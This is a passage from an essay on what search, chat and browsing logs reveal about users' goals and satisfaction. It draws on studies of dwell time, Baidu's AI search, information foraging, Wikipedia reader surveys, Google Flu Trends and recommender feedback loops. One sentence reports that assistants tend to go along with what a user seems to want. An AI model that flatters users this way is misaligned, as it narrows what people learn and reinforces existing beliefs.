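The users had also ticked reasons for their ratings, so it was possible to check whether the model had identified those reasons or only guessed the score. One person searched for "Conference poster layout", had the summary on the screen for 43 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the model with less training interpreted the 43 seconds as a sign that the summary was comprehensive, and the new query as a sign that it had missed the point. The user had actually complained that the summary was too long. The fully trained model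 identified this complaint, but across the whole test it identified at least one of the user's reasons in only half of the cases.

Premise 4 is therefore weak for a single search, even with a detailed log and a model that can read the page. It is stronger as a claim about averages over many similar searches, if nothing else about the page has changed. This is a problem for the tests companies use to choose between designs, because a new design usually changes how long people take to read and how much they need to click.

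### Baidu's test of its AI search

In 2025 Baidu compared a new AI search system with its existing one on 1% of its traffic. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats four measures as indicators of user satisfaction. All four showed small but statistically significant changes, and the researchers concluded that the new system substantially improved engagement. Each change also has an explanation less favorable to the new system.

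| Measure | Change | Favourable explanation | Unfavourable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that people reworded or replaced | −1.45% | The first answer was enough | People gave up sooner |
| Page views | +1.04% | People found more worth reading | People needed more pages to find the answer |
| Dwell time | +0.52% | People were absorbed | The answers took longer to read |
| Daily users | +1.85% | People liked it and came back | People came back with unfinished questions |

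Dwell time is the hardest measure to defend as a sign of success. In one of the paper's examples, both systems correctly answered "How tall is Mount Tai?" with 1,545 metres. If one system puts the number in a snippet and the other puts it in a paragraph, users will spend longer on the paragraph and have a slightly worse experience.

The increase in page views may not mean that anyone read more. If both figures are totals for the test group, the number of users grew faster than page views, and the average user viewed about 0.8% fewer pages a day than before. That could be a good sign, since an AI answer is supposed to save people from opening pages, but then the rise in total page views can't also be evidence of satisfaction.

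The new system may still have been better. In a separate blind comparison, professional annotators preferred the AI system's results for complex questions, by a net margin of 13% of the questions, and had no overall preference on simple ones. Annotators are judging results for other people's questions, but they can check whether an answer is correct and complete, which dwell time doesn't measure. The rise in daily users is also fairly good evidence, because people had to decide to come back. Baidu's researchers seem to have become more cautious about interpreting long visits since then. Daiting Shi, who worked on the 2025 test, co-wrote the 2026 paper with Wang that explains why a long visit can mean either satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

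### When a chat goes silent

A chat log gives even less evidence of whether the user was satisfied. The answer is in the conversation, so the user doesn't need to click anything, and most conversations end when the user stops typing. Williams and colleagues noted that a person who stops searching is either satisfied or giving up, and the same is true of a person who stops replying to an assistant. If the tremor patient asks whether a shaking hand means Parkinson's disease, reads the answer and writes nothing more, he may be reassured or frightened, or he may have decided that the assistant is useless and opened a different one.

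Leaving without a click shouldn't be taken as a sign of success. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people sent to AI Mode clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as normal, and they rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower. Ordinary summaries also reduced clicks, but didn't lower satisfaction. The AI Mode results are only exploratory, because the extension forced AI Mode on people for every search and many removed the extension or found a way round it. Those who stayed to answer the survey were probably more tolerant of AI Mode, so the average participant may have liked it even less.

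We can't tell from the users who reply what the silent ones thought. Suppose that after 1,000 conversations with an assistant, 35 users say thank you, 120 complain and 845 write nothing. At least two very different situations would produce this log.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 500 |
| Of these, say thank you | 35 | 35 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 500 |
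| Of these, complain | 120 | 120 |
| Silent users | 845 | 845 |
| Share of silent users who are satisfied | 79% | 55% |

Under the first explanation, 40% of dissatisfied users complain, compared with only 24% under the second. The rest leave quietly. A developer who trains a model on users' follow-up messages would have the same 155 messages in both cases. Rewarding answers that keep the conversation going would instead count all 845 silent users as failures, including the hundreds who left because they had what they needed.

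The developer needs information from the silent users to choose between the two explanations. Asking a random sample of them a question such as "Did that solve it?" would help, but only some would answer, and people who have given up on an assistant may be the least likely to. A user's return the next day with the same question is also a useful clue, but a patient who went to a doctor instead won't leave that clue in the logs.

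## Exploring, as against pursuing a settled goal

People who look up a pharmacy's opening hours know what they want before they open a page. Premise 5 is that, in general, the goal exists before the act. Sometimes it plainly doesn't. A person with a free evening may open pages about beekeeping, pottery and choirs without yet wanting to do any of them, and may have settled on one by bedtime. To use the premise, an analyst has to know whether the person in the log was exploring or pursuing a settled goal.

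### Foraging for information

In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) adapted biologists' models of how animals search for food into the best-developed theory of browsing. They claim that people tend to browse in ways that gain the most useful information for their effort.

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) gives a fuller version of the theory and adds three terms. Information scent is the set of cues, such as a title or snippet, from which a person guesses what lies behind a link. A patch is a cluster of information, such as a website or results page, which a person works through and leaves when it yields too little. The diet is the range of sources a person is willing to use. For example, someone might read only official health sites when in a hurry, but also read forums when they have an hour to spare.

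### When to leave a page

The theory's rule for leaving a patch comes from the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Charnov published in 1976. As Eliassen (2009) summarises it, an animal should leave when its current rate of intake falls to the average rate for the whole habitat.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Let $g(t)$ be the value a reader has gained after $t$ seconds on a page, and let $c$ be the number of seconds it takes to reach the next one. If all pages are alike, the reader's average rate of gain, including travel, is

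$$R(t)=\frac{g(t)}{t+c}.$$

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

$$g'(t)=\frac{g(t)}{t+c}.$$

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the average rate. Staying on the page raises the average as long as the current rate is higher, so the reader should leave once the current rate falls below the average.

Suppose that $g(t)=10(1-e^{-t/20})$, so a page is worth 10 units in all and most of the value comes early. The condition simplifies to

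$$e^{t/20}=1+\frac{t+c}{20},$$

which has to be solved numerically.

| | Next source 5 seconds away | Next source 30 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to leave | 13 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Value gained by then | 4.7 of 10 | 7.4 of 10 |
| Average gain per second | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The reader is equally interested in the page in both columns, but spends twice as long on it in the second because the alternatives take longer to reach. If they took 40 seconds to reach, the same reader would stay just over 30 seconds, and the usual dwell-time rule would count the reader as satisfied.

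The 10 cancels out of the condition, so doubling the value of every page would not change the best leaving times. Quality does affect time on a page when one page is better than the rest. If a reader whose next source is 5 seconds away finds a single page worth 20 units, then under the rule they should stay for about 27 seconds. A reader with a slow connection should spend just as long on an ordinary page, so the two log entries would be the same.

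The 14-second visit in the tremor session is close to the first column. It could have been an ordinary visit to an ordinary page by someone who could easily open nine other results.

Eliassen raises the problem of how a forager could know the habitat's average rate. People presumably estimate it from the pages they have seen so far, and one model of web browsing works roughly this way.

### A test on recorded browsing

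Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built a program that simulates a person choosing links. It calculates scent from how often words occur together in a large collection of text. For a word in the person's goal and a word in a link, the strength of the association is approximately

$$\log\frac{P(\text{both words})}{P(\text{first word})\,P(\text{second word})}.$$

If "medical" appears in 2% of passages and "patient" in 1%, they would appear together by chance in 0.02%. If they actually appear together in 0.4%, that is 20 times the chance rate, and a link containing "patient" has a strong scent for someone who wants medical information.

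The program evaluates links one at a time from the top of the page. After each link it can go on to the next, click the best one so far, or return to the previous page. The score for returning is

$$\text{average scent of previous page}-\text{average scent of links read so far}-5,$$

where the 5 is the cost of going back. In Fu and Pirolli's example, the previous average is 10 and the links on the new page have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and then 2 for all the rest. After four links the score is 10 − 7 − 5 = −2, so going back is unattractive. After eight it is 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, and going back has become the likeliest move. Like a forager following the leaving rule, the program gives up on a page that is doing worse than its recent experience.

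The test used recordings of 590 sessions in which 74 people looked for answers either in Yahoo's help pages or on the internal website of PARC, the research centre where Pirolli worked. A typical question was how rotisserie scoring works in fantasy baseball. The researchers had asked people not to use the sites' search boxes. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each version of the program accounted for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

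| | Yahoo help | PARC site |
|---|---|---|
| Links chosen, full model | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Links chosen, earlier version that ignores link order | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Links chosen, model based on position | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Going back a page, full model | 0.80 | 0.73 |

This is a good fit for a model of human behaviour, though two choices in the analysis helped. Whenever the model picked a different link from the participants, Fu and Pirolli put it back on the participants' path, so its errors couldn't accumulate. When they let it run freely, it found the right page less often than people did on all the easier tasks. They also dropped the 30% of pages with the fewest visits, because those visits seemed "more random than systematic". Any browsing out of curiosity would probably have shown up in those visits.

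The evidence on leaving a whole website is much weaker. In an earlier experiment with only a few participants, average scent fell just before people left a site, as the theory predicts, but the fall was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56).

The main limitation for premise 5 is that the researchers assigned every goal and gave it to the program as an input. They also left a term out of their equations because the goal stays constant throughout the task. The results show that a known, fixed goal predicts clicks fairly well. An analyst with a log has to infer the goal from the clicks, and the user may not have had a fixed goal.

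Bates's older account of searching, reviewed in *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026), does not rely on that assumption. Bates compared searchers to people picking berries scattered over many bushes. In this account, each thing they find can change their understanding of the problem, and therefore what they look for next. The last query of a session may express a need that didn't exist at the first.

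### A click that buys information

Exploitation means acting on what people already know they want, while exploration means finding out what is available or what they want. The distinction matters for logs because someone who is exploring can have a good reason to click something they expect to like less than another option.

Suppose a keen cook has a favourite recipe site worth 6 points a visit. She notices a new site, which she thinks has a 20% chance of being worth 10 points a visit and an 80% chance of being worth 2. On average, then, a visit to the new site is worth 3.6, and trying it costs her 2.4 points compared with the old one. But one visit will tell her which kind of site it is. If it turns out to be the better kind, she gains 4 points on every later visit, and if not, she goes back to her favourite. With $n$ later visits ahead of her, trying the new site is worth

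$$0.2\times 4\times n-2.4.$$

This is positive when she expects more than three further visits. A cook planning one last dinner before moving into a hotel should stay with the old site, even if her tastes and beliefs are the same.

The log would contain a click on the new site and none on the favourite. An analyst who took the click as a sign of preference would conclude that she preferred the new site, when she expected it to be worse and had an 80% chance of being right. She clicked to find out what the site was like, and she may be content to have learned that it is bad.

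Exploration also undermines the more careful reading of clicks as comparisons between results. Joachims and colleagues inferred that a clicked result looked better than the ones the person skipped above it. An explorer may skip the top result because she read it yesterday.

*Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* includes the value of information in the rule for when to leave a source. It argues that an adaptive organism should value information separately from any immediate reward, and that curiosity and boredom may be how people feel that value. A curious reader could therefore stay on a page well after it has stopped helping with anything she is trying to do.

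### Can a log show that someone is exploring?

If software could detect exploration, an analyst could set those sessions aside and apply premise 5 to the rest. Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues tried to detect it in a 2016 study, *Is Exploratory Search Different?*, with 32 computer scientists and a search tool modelled on Google Scholar. They took their categories from Marchionini's 2006 framework, which separates lookup, where the person wants something definite such as a fact or a particular document, from exploratory search, where the person is learning about a subject or investigating it. Marchionini drew the categories as overlapping clouds because people often look things up while exploring.

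Each participant did six tasks. Two were clearly lookup, such as finding the first article on a method, and two were clearly exploration, such as learning about a new research topic. The other two were borderline. One was to compare two kinds of machine learning, which is open-ended but has an obvious structure. The other was to list three common methods of a certain kind, which has a definite answer but requires several sources.

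People who were learning about a topic began with short queries, often just its name. They spent an average of 493 seconds on their first query, compared with 116 seconds when they were looking for a fact, and made about twice as many clicks. One participant described opening everything that seemed relevant "to get an idea". Their eye movements before the first click didn't differ measurably between tasks, and they scrolled deeper only later.

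A program that used only behaviour during the first query could tell clear lookups from clear explorations 85% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With borderline tasks included, its accuracy fell to 60%. The listing task caused much of the difficulty. Participants knew exactly what they had to find, but many looked like explorers because they kept searching after they had found it to check that it was right.

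When the researchers relabelled the listing task as exploratory, accuracy rose to 76%. This overstates the improvement, because four of the six tasks were then exploratory and a program that always answered "exploratory" would have scored 67%. A second measure, which this imbalance doesn't affect, also rose from 0.66 to 0.78 (guessing would score 0.5), so the new label probably fits the participants' behaviour better, although it fits what they were trying to do less well.

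*Exploration or Fact-Finding* reports better results with an ordinary web search engine. Its models distinguished exploration from fact-finding with 74% to 92% accuracy, depending on the model and the data, and reached 86% within the first four interactions.

Real logs would be harder to classify. If a detector is 85% accurate on both kinds of session but only a fifth of sessions are exploratory, it will correctly flag 17 of every 100 sessions and wrongly flag another 12. About four in ten flagged sessions would therefore come from people with a definite question. Athukorala and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people doing difficult lookups issue many queries and view many results, much as explorers do. Someone who enjoys a subject and wants to read more may leave a similar record to someone who can't find a form and wants to stop searching.

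It is also somewhat unclear what a detector should detect. In *Searching the literature*, Soufan (2022) finds little consensus on what exploratory search means. Many researchers use the literature review as their standard example, while others regard it as a structured process with a clear goal. *Interpreting and Leveraging Browser Interaction*, which recorded people's web browser activity, reports that the same search behaviour can support several interpretations, including contradictory ones.

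### Asking Wikipedia's readers why they came

In laboratory studies of exploration, participants explore because a researcher has told them to. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (Singer, Lemmerich et al., 2017) studied people who had come to the site on their own. For a week in March 2016, the researchers asked a random sample of English Wikipedia readers why they were reading the current article, and 29,372 answered. They then matched each answer to the reader's session in Wikipedia's server logs, and gave more weight to the kinds of reader who seldom responded.

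People could choose more than one motive. The most common were that the topic had come up in the media (30%), that they wanted to learn about something important to them (25%), and that the topic had come up in a conversation (22%). One in five said they were bored or exploring at random, and 16% were reading for work or school.

The clearest patterns came from bored readers and from people reading for work or school. Bored readers tended to follow links from article to article, move on quickly and change subject. People reading for work or school stayed longer on each page, used desktop computers and read about subjects such as mathematics and history. These patterns are real across groups of readers, but they are a poor guide to why any one person is reading.

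| Clue in the log | Motive | Share of all readers with this motive | Share of readers with the clue who have it | Share of readers with the motive who show the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came from another Wikipedia page | Bored or exploring | 19.5% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| At least three page requests in the session | Bored or exploring | 19.5% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
| Desktop version | Work or school | 16.1% | 26.1% | 57.8% |
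| Article on mathematics | Work or school | 16.1% | 34.8% | 17.1% |

The first row is the strongest sign of boredom the researchers found. Even so, 71% of the people who had followed an internal link didn't say they were bored or exploring, and 86% of all the people who did say so had arrived some other way.

Readers also said whether they wanted a quick fact, an overview or a deep understanding, and whether they already knew the topic, but no feature of their path through several pages differed significantly with either answer. Readers who wanted to learn for its own sake chose different subjects but didn't navigate differently. When Singer and colleagues tried to predict survey answers from the logs, they did only slightly better than simple baselines.

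Knowing which article someone is reading isn't enough to tell why they are reading it, either. Of 222 people who answered while reading about Donald Trump, 38% were bored, 32% had come because of media coverage and 24% because of a conversation. Singer and colleagues suggest that motives may also change during a session, as when a student starts with an assignment and drifts into procrastination. They surveyed each reader on only one page, so they couldn't detect such changes.

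Lemmerich, Sáez-Trumper and colleagues repeated the study in 14 languages in June 2017, with over 210,000 answers (*Why the World Reads Wikipedia*, 2018). The behaviour associated with boredom was fairly consistent across languages. On average, 14% of readers had come from another Wikipedia page, and the share was 9.5 percentage points higher for bored readers than for others. The behaviour associated with work and school varied much more between languages. In the English edition, people interested in current events again read longer articles, but this wasn't true across the languages as a whole.

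The replication also found weak signs of patterns that had not been apparent in 2017. Readers who wanted a deep understanding were 4 percentage points more likely than others to make at least three requests. A difference that small is useful for comparing large groups of readers, but it is almost no help in telling whether a particular reader wants a deep understanding.

Both surveys offered boredom and random exploration as a single option, so the responses don't distinguish people passing time from people following their curiosity. The share who chose it ranged from about 10% in Hindi, Romanian and Ukrainian to over 20% in English, Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Lemmerich and colleagues acknowledge that some of that gap may reflect differences between countries in how embarrassing it is to admit to boredom.

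Many visits have no path to interpret. Earlier research cited in *Going Down the Rabbit Hole* (2022) found that 78% of Wikipedia reading sessions consisted of a single page.

*Feeling Wistful* (2026) gives some idea of how goals arise during longer sessions. Participants followed their curiosity through Wikipedia for 15 minutes and visited a median of 15 articles. One said that "in trying to answer those questions, I'll come up with new questions", so their later clicks served goals that formed during the session. Another came across questions they already had but had never made time for. Premise 5 holds only for the second participant, and a list of the articles each person visited would not reveal this difference.

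### If exploring is the goal

A defender of premise 5 can answer that exploration is itself a goal. Before her first click, the person with the free evening already wanted to find out what hobbies there were. An assistant can help with that as well as it can help someone find opening hours.

This is right, and it supports the premise at a general level, but it doesn't justify the usual next step of inferring the goal from the content of the pages. Suppose she spent longest on beekeeping. An assistant that assumed a settled goal might send her a list of hives and protective suits. If she was exploring, it would do better to compare beekeeping with the other hobbies on cost and how social they are, and perhaps suggest one she hadn't come across.

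Athukorala and colleagues recommend something similar for search engines, with more varied results for people who are exploring and narrower ones for people looking something up. Choosing between the two doesn't require certainty about what the person is doing. Suppose that giving a single finished answer to someone who is exploring does three times as much harm as giving options to someone who wanted an answer. If $p$ is the chance that the person is exploring, options are the better response when $3p>1-p$, that is, when $p$ is above 25%. About 59% of the people flagged by the unreliable detector described above really are exploring, so under this assumption even that detector would be worth acting on.

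The same caution applies to what an assistant remembers. The evening's reading may have convinced her that she would hate keeping bees. "Read about several hobbies, including beekeeping" would be a safer memory than "interested in beekeeping", since it stays true whatever she decided.

### When an assistant does the looking

Azzopardi and Roegiest argue that generative AI is changing people from foragers into farmers. Instead of gathering information from many sources, they prompt an assistant and refine what it generates. The paper's running example is a researcher writing about the "laws" of information retrieval. She would once have run many searches, opened articles and followed citations. Now she asks the assistant for a list, asks for more detail on each law, has it shorten the descriptions, and tells it that Murphy's law isn't relevant.

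The new record is better in one respect, because she put her judgement of Murphy's law into words and an analyst doesn't have to infer it from a short visit. But her remark may not reflect a goal she started with, since she may have worked out what she meant by a "law" only when she saw one that didn't belong.

Most of the clues that Athukorala and colleagues found would not help identify exploration in an assistant's logs. Explorers in that experiment typed short first queries and scrolled a long way down the results. But a chat has no results list, and the studies that Azzopardi and Roegiest review found that people write longer prompts to an assistant than to a search engine. A long, detailed prompt can also make a user seem more decided than they are. The researcher might specify chronological order, a table and full citations while having very little idea of what she wants to argue.

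Times on the page would change too. If an assistant cuts the time needed to reach the next source from 30 seconds to one, the best time to spend on the same page, according to the leaving rule, falls from 27 seconds to six. An analyst comparing the two logs might mistake the shorter visits for a loss of interest.

Azzopardi and Roegiest also warn that people may explore less. Assistants tend to go along with what a user seems to want, so repeated prompting could produce material that increasingly matches what the person already believed. They didn't test this hypothesis, which comes from a perspectives paper, but they cite early studies in which heavy users of AI engaged less critically with what they read. If they are right, logs will contain fewer signs of changing goals, partly because people's goals change less and partly because the changes happen where nobody records them.

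Some of the exploring will continue, but software will do it. The log might contain only one sentence from the researcher, as with the daughter whose agent looked for a neurologist. The articles the agent then opened and abandoned would be evidence about how it ranks sources.

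## Behaviour that the platform produces

Premise 6 is that the platform did not produce the behaviour. This can be false even for people who arrive with a settled goal, because the page's design can affect how they pursue it. Behaviour is platform-shaped if the same person would not have done it on a different design. The patient in the tremor session picked "hand tremor parkinson's" from a suggestion list. He might have typed those words into a plain search box anyway, or he might never have thought of Parkinson's. We can't tell from the log, because it only records what he did on the design he saw.

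Nobody can do the same search on two designs at once, but an experimenter can show different designs at random and compare the averages.

### Moving the first result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this with Google's ranking. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that rearranged some of their results pages, with a new random choice for every search. Over five months it collected data on about 57,000 everyday searches. For any one result, the effect of a rearrangement is

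$$\delta=P(\text{click in the new arrangement})-P(\text{click in Google's arrangement}).$$

Google's first result lost 42% of its clicks when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved down two. The loss was 66% when the extension both lowered the result and added advertisements or shopping boxes. If clicks depended only on stable preferences, $\delta$ would be zero.

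So at least 42 of every 100 clicks on the first result depended on its being first. The experiment can't identify which 42, so it is of limited use to an analyst studying one particular click. The share also depends on which alternative design is used for comparison, as the difference between 42% and 66% shows. No page is a neutral comparison, because every list of results has to put something at the top.

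### Autoplay and other defaults

A default is what happens if the user does nothing. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it, and viewers who dislike this have to find a setting on the website to turn it off.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment in which 38 regular viewers turned autoplay off and another 38, chosen at random, left it on. Over 10 to 17 days, the viewers without autoplay watched 21 minutes less per day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They also took about 24 seconds longer between videos. The time between sessions didn't change, so they seem to have come back as often as before but stopped sooner.

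The participants knew they had changed the setting, which may have made them more conscious of their viewing. They also shared their accounts with two other people on average, so some of the recorded minutes were somebody else's viewing. The study is small, but the effect is large enough to matter to anyone who uses viewing time to measure how much people like a series. The effect doesn't show whether the viewers were glad of the extra 21 minutes.

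Recommendations next to a video may also prolong a session. In a user study with *WatchLens* (2026), a platform for experiments on video recommendation, researchers varied only the recommendations on the page where people watch, keeping the videos, the interface and the home page's recommendation method the same. The results were consistent with these recommendations affecting both how long people watched each video and whether they went on to another.

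### Keywords for search engines, sentences for assistants

People adapt how they write to the system they are using. A woman who would ask her pharmacist "Could my new inhaler be making my hands shake?" might type "inhaler shaky hands" into a search engine. She might write three sentences to an assistant, including the name of the inhaler and the date she started it. Her need is the same each time, but she has learned that search engines work well with keywords and that assistants can use more detail.

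Some evidence of this comes from a single service, the Chinese platform Meituan. Research cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found that introducing AI-generated search answers there changed how people worded their queries and increased their purchases.

An analyst who compared a search log with a chat log could easily mistake this habit for a difference between people, and conclude that the assistant's users have more complicated problems or are more willing to talk about them. That may be partly true, but the analyst would need to check by looking at the same people using both systems.

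### Suggested searches and Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a platform changing its own evidence. Google built it to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but typically with a two-week delay. If people searched for flu when they fell ill, Google could produce an estimate almost immediately.

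*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google built Google Flu Trends by looking through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence. If only one in a million did, that would be 50 terms, more than the 45 in the finished model. The developers noticed that searches about high school basketball followed the flu figures, because both peak in winter, and removed them. But the first version was still, in the paper's words, "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

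Google revised the model in 2009. Its estimates were more than 50% too high in the winter of 2011–12, and the next winter they reached more than double the CDC's figure. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause of the errors than alarming news stories that made healthy people search for flu. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might get a suggestion about flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Lazer and colleagues accept that news stories, a common explanation, may have contributed, but they point out that the errors lasted for more than two years and that the revised model had worked during earlier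 scares.

Suppose 1,000 people search for a cough, and 100 of them then search for flu. If a list of possible diagnoses prompts another 100 to search for flu, flu searches double even though no more people have it. A model that assumes flu searches are proportional to flu cases will estimate twice as much flu.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The long run of overestimates began about two months after Google announced the first change. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with the model's errors, as expected if the new features had prompted them. But Google never published the 45 terms, and it was changing search in many other ways. It reported 86 changes on its blog for June and July 2012 alone. Nobody outside Google could run the old search engine alongside the new one, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

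The failure doesn't show that the searches were useless. Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating current flu levels:

| Estimate based on | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern | 0.311 |
| All of these, plus Flu Trends' own recent errors | 0.232 |

Flu Trends alone did worse than the out-of-date official figures, but adding it to those figures reduced their error by a quarter. The combined model can correct for a change in search behaviour even when the cause is unknown. If Flu Trends' estimates have been far too high for several weeks, the model lowers them.

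Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in *Twitter* (2014), after an exchange with Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze in the journal *Science*, that other projects using such data need not have Flu Trends' problems. Google revised the Flu Trends model again in October 2013, but the same team's evaluation of the next winter was titled *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

The correction works only because the CDC counts patients independently of what anyone types. An assistant that infers a person's goals has no independent source to check its inferences against unless it asks the person.

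### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Flu searches rose without a matching rise in flu. Visits to a website can also fall without a fall in interest, as seems to have happened recently with Wikipedia. In May 2024 Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States. Germany and France did not get them by default until 2025 or later.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this difference to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost because of the summaries. They counted monthly visits from search engines to about half a million articles that exist in both English and German.

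| Average monthly visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English version | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German version | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to both versions fell, perhaps partly because of the season, so the summaries can't have caused the whole English decline. English visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 94.5%, a relative fall of 5.45%. A similar comparison with French gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

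The articles cover the same subjects in each language, so if people everywhere had lost interest in a subject, visits to both versions should have fallen. It also seems unlikely that English speakers suddenly became less curious. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people randomly chosen to see the summaries clicked through to fewer websites than the others, so a lack of curiosity can't explain the difference.

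The study measures visits and doesn't measure interest directly. Something else, such as a faster move to chatbots, may have affected English readers more than others after May 2024. The trends before May were similar but not identical, and the result for German holds only if any unrelated divergence afterwards was at most 40% of the largest earlier one (35% for French). A comparison with Japanese gave a much larger fall of 16.5%, but the researchers use it only to support the direction of the effect, which is more certain than its size.

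The effect on the people who saw a summary was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Anyone who uses Wikipedia visits to track public interest would need to allow for the effect of summaries, or they would mistake the drop in visits for English speakers losing interest in half a million subjects.

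### How two equally popular recipes drift apart

The platform's influence on behaviour can grow through a feedback loop, in which a model learns from clicks on what it displayed and then displays more of whatever got the clicks.

Suppose a recipe site can show each visitor only one soup, lentil or tomato, and 20% of visitors like each soup enough to click. The site gets 1,000 visitors in each round and first shows each soup to half of them. After every round, it moves 200 displays to the soup with more clicks.

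| Round | Lentil shown to | Lentil clicks | Tomato shown to | Tomato clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 104 | 500 | 96 |
| 2 | 700 | 140 | 300 | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 180 | 100 | 20 |

The gap of eight clicks in the first round is due to chance. By the third round, the lentil soup gets nine times as many clicks as the tomato soup, although people like them equally.

The mistake is easy to find if the site recorded what it displayed. Over the three rounds, 20.2% of the people who saw the lentil soup clicked it, compared with 19.6% for the tomato soup. But after one more adjustment the site will stop showing the tomato soup, and then it will get no new clicks to show that people like it.

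*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this kind of loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item, influenced by their own taste and the order of the list. Some simulations trained the recommender once, and others retrained it at each of 90 steps on all the choices so far.

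The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They compared this with the similarity under a perfect recommender that knew everyone's tastes, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With constant retraining, all four realistic recommenders made users' choices more similar than their tastes justified, without making users better off. The users who got the least value from their choices also tended to be those whose choices had become most similar.

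A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions. In this one, an item in second place was 57% as attractive to users as the same item in first place, and users had to choose something at every step. Real people can ignore the list, search for what they want or leave.

### Would the clicks have happened anyway?

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) found that recommendations had much less influence in real shopping data. In the paper's example, someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks a recommendation for a winter hat. The recommender gets the credit, but the shopper may have been planning to search for a hat next.

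To separate the two possibilities, they looked for products that had a sudden surge of visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed almost constant. The steady direct visits suggest that interest in the recommended products hadn't risen too, so the recommendation probably caused any extra clicks on them.

Suppose a page normally has 100 visitors a day, and 12 of them click a recommendation. One day the page gets an extra 1,000 visitors, and recommendation clicks go up by 30. The recommendation therefore seems to cause clicks from 3% of visitors. On a normal day that would be 3 clicks, so the other 9 would have happened anyway.

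The real results were close to this. The study used nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people and found more than 4,000 suitable surges. Recommendations caused clicks from about 3% of visitors, and at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. Recommendations appeared to produce about 30% of all product visits, but on this estimate they caused only about 8%. A randomised experiment at a Latin American shopping site had found a similar effect, with recommendations increasing page views by 5% to 9%.

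The estimate covers only Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which was the same for every visitor to a page. The sample also overrepresented ebooks and popular products. Requiring steady traffic to the recommended products tended to select less interesting ones, which lowers the estimated influence, but the loosest version of this requirement raised the estimate only from 3% to about 4%.

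These findings are compatible with a strong feedback loop, as the soup example illustrates. In the third round, 200 of the 1,000 visitors like each soup. Suppose three-quarters of the people who like a soup would search for it if the site didn't feature it.

| | Lentil | Tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Click the featured recipe | 180 | 20 |
| Don't see it featured, but search for it | 15 | 135 |
| Total visits | 195 | 155 |

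As in the Amazon estimate, 75% of the clicks on featured recipes would have happened anyway. Total visits are similar, but a model that learns only from clicks on featured recipes will still learn from a nine-to-one ratio and continue to favour the lentil soup.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of one page's recommendations at one time, with the rest of Amazon unchanged, while Chaney and colleagues simulated how such effects build up over many rounds. A shopper who would have searched for the hat anyway may know about it only because Amazon recommended it to her friends the previous year. So Premise 6 can be true of most individual clicks on recommendations but false of the totals a model learns from.

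A feedback loop doesn't have to make everyone watch the same things. About 80% of viewing on Netflix comes through its recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers that compared a version of the recommender frozen in February 2025 with one that Netflix kept improving for the next 60 days. The improved version moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. The sum of the titles' squared shares of plays, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 1.2%, and viewing time rose by 0.37%.

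Aridor and colleagues explain this with popularity bias. Recommenders tend to favour popular titles because they have too little data on others, and a better recommender can learn more from the same data. The least popular titles hardly benefited. The researchers all worked for Netflix. They compared a newer recommender with an older one, so the experiment can't show what people would watch without a recommender.

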